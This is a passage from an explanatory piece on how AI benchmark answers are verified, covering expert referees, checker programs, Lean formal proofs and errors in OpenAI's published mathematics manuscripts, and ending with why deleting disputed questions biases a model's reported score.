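Expert time is also scarce. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In the second batch of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten hard mathematics problems, two or three referees reviewed each question and graded the answers on a four-step scale from essentially flawless to rejected. Harvard FAS reports that for the middle grades, the referees also recorded whether the fault was in the mathematics or the citations. Reviewing thousands of problems this carefully is not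 feasible. Experts can also share a mistake, as when all 12 teachers in the video experiment accepted a wrong account of DNA replication.

A program can check some answers without an answer key. If a problem asks for a number with certain properties, a short program can test whether the model's number has them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, limited to those whose solutions a program can verify. Running code is less decisive in software disputes, because the tests themselves may be in dispute. The agents that audited SWE-Bench Pro therefore also read the surrounding code to see whether a competent programmer could have inferred an unstated requirement.

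Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check, because a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before if the proof is written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some of which had Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company withdrew three a day later because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its argument, and it revised 14 more. None of the three had a Lean proof, as the blogger thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Lean might well have caught the error, but translating a proof into Lean takes work, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found that only one of the 30 manuscripts he reviewed had a formal proof.

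A Lean check also covers only what is in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but a computer could also certify a proof of a slightly different claim from the one in dispute, so people still have to compare the formal statement with the original question. They also need access to the proof. OpenAI has kept its 1,147-page argument on another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, private while five physicists decide what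 to do with it.

To establish when a canal opened, someone has to find a reliable record, such as a newspaper report of the opening ceremony, because neither Lean nor a test program can check the date. If no good evidence turns up, the developer can follow Zhai and colleagues and keep the question in a separate, uncertain group. Deleting disputed questions would bias the score again. In the example of 1,000 questions, a developer who deleted all 55 disagreements, including the 15 questions the model got wrong, would report that the model had answered every remaining question correctly.
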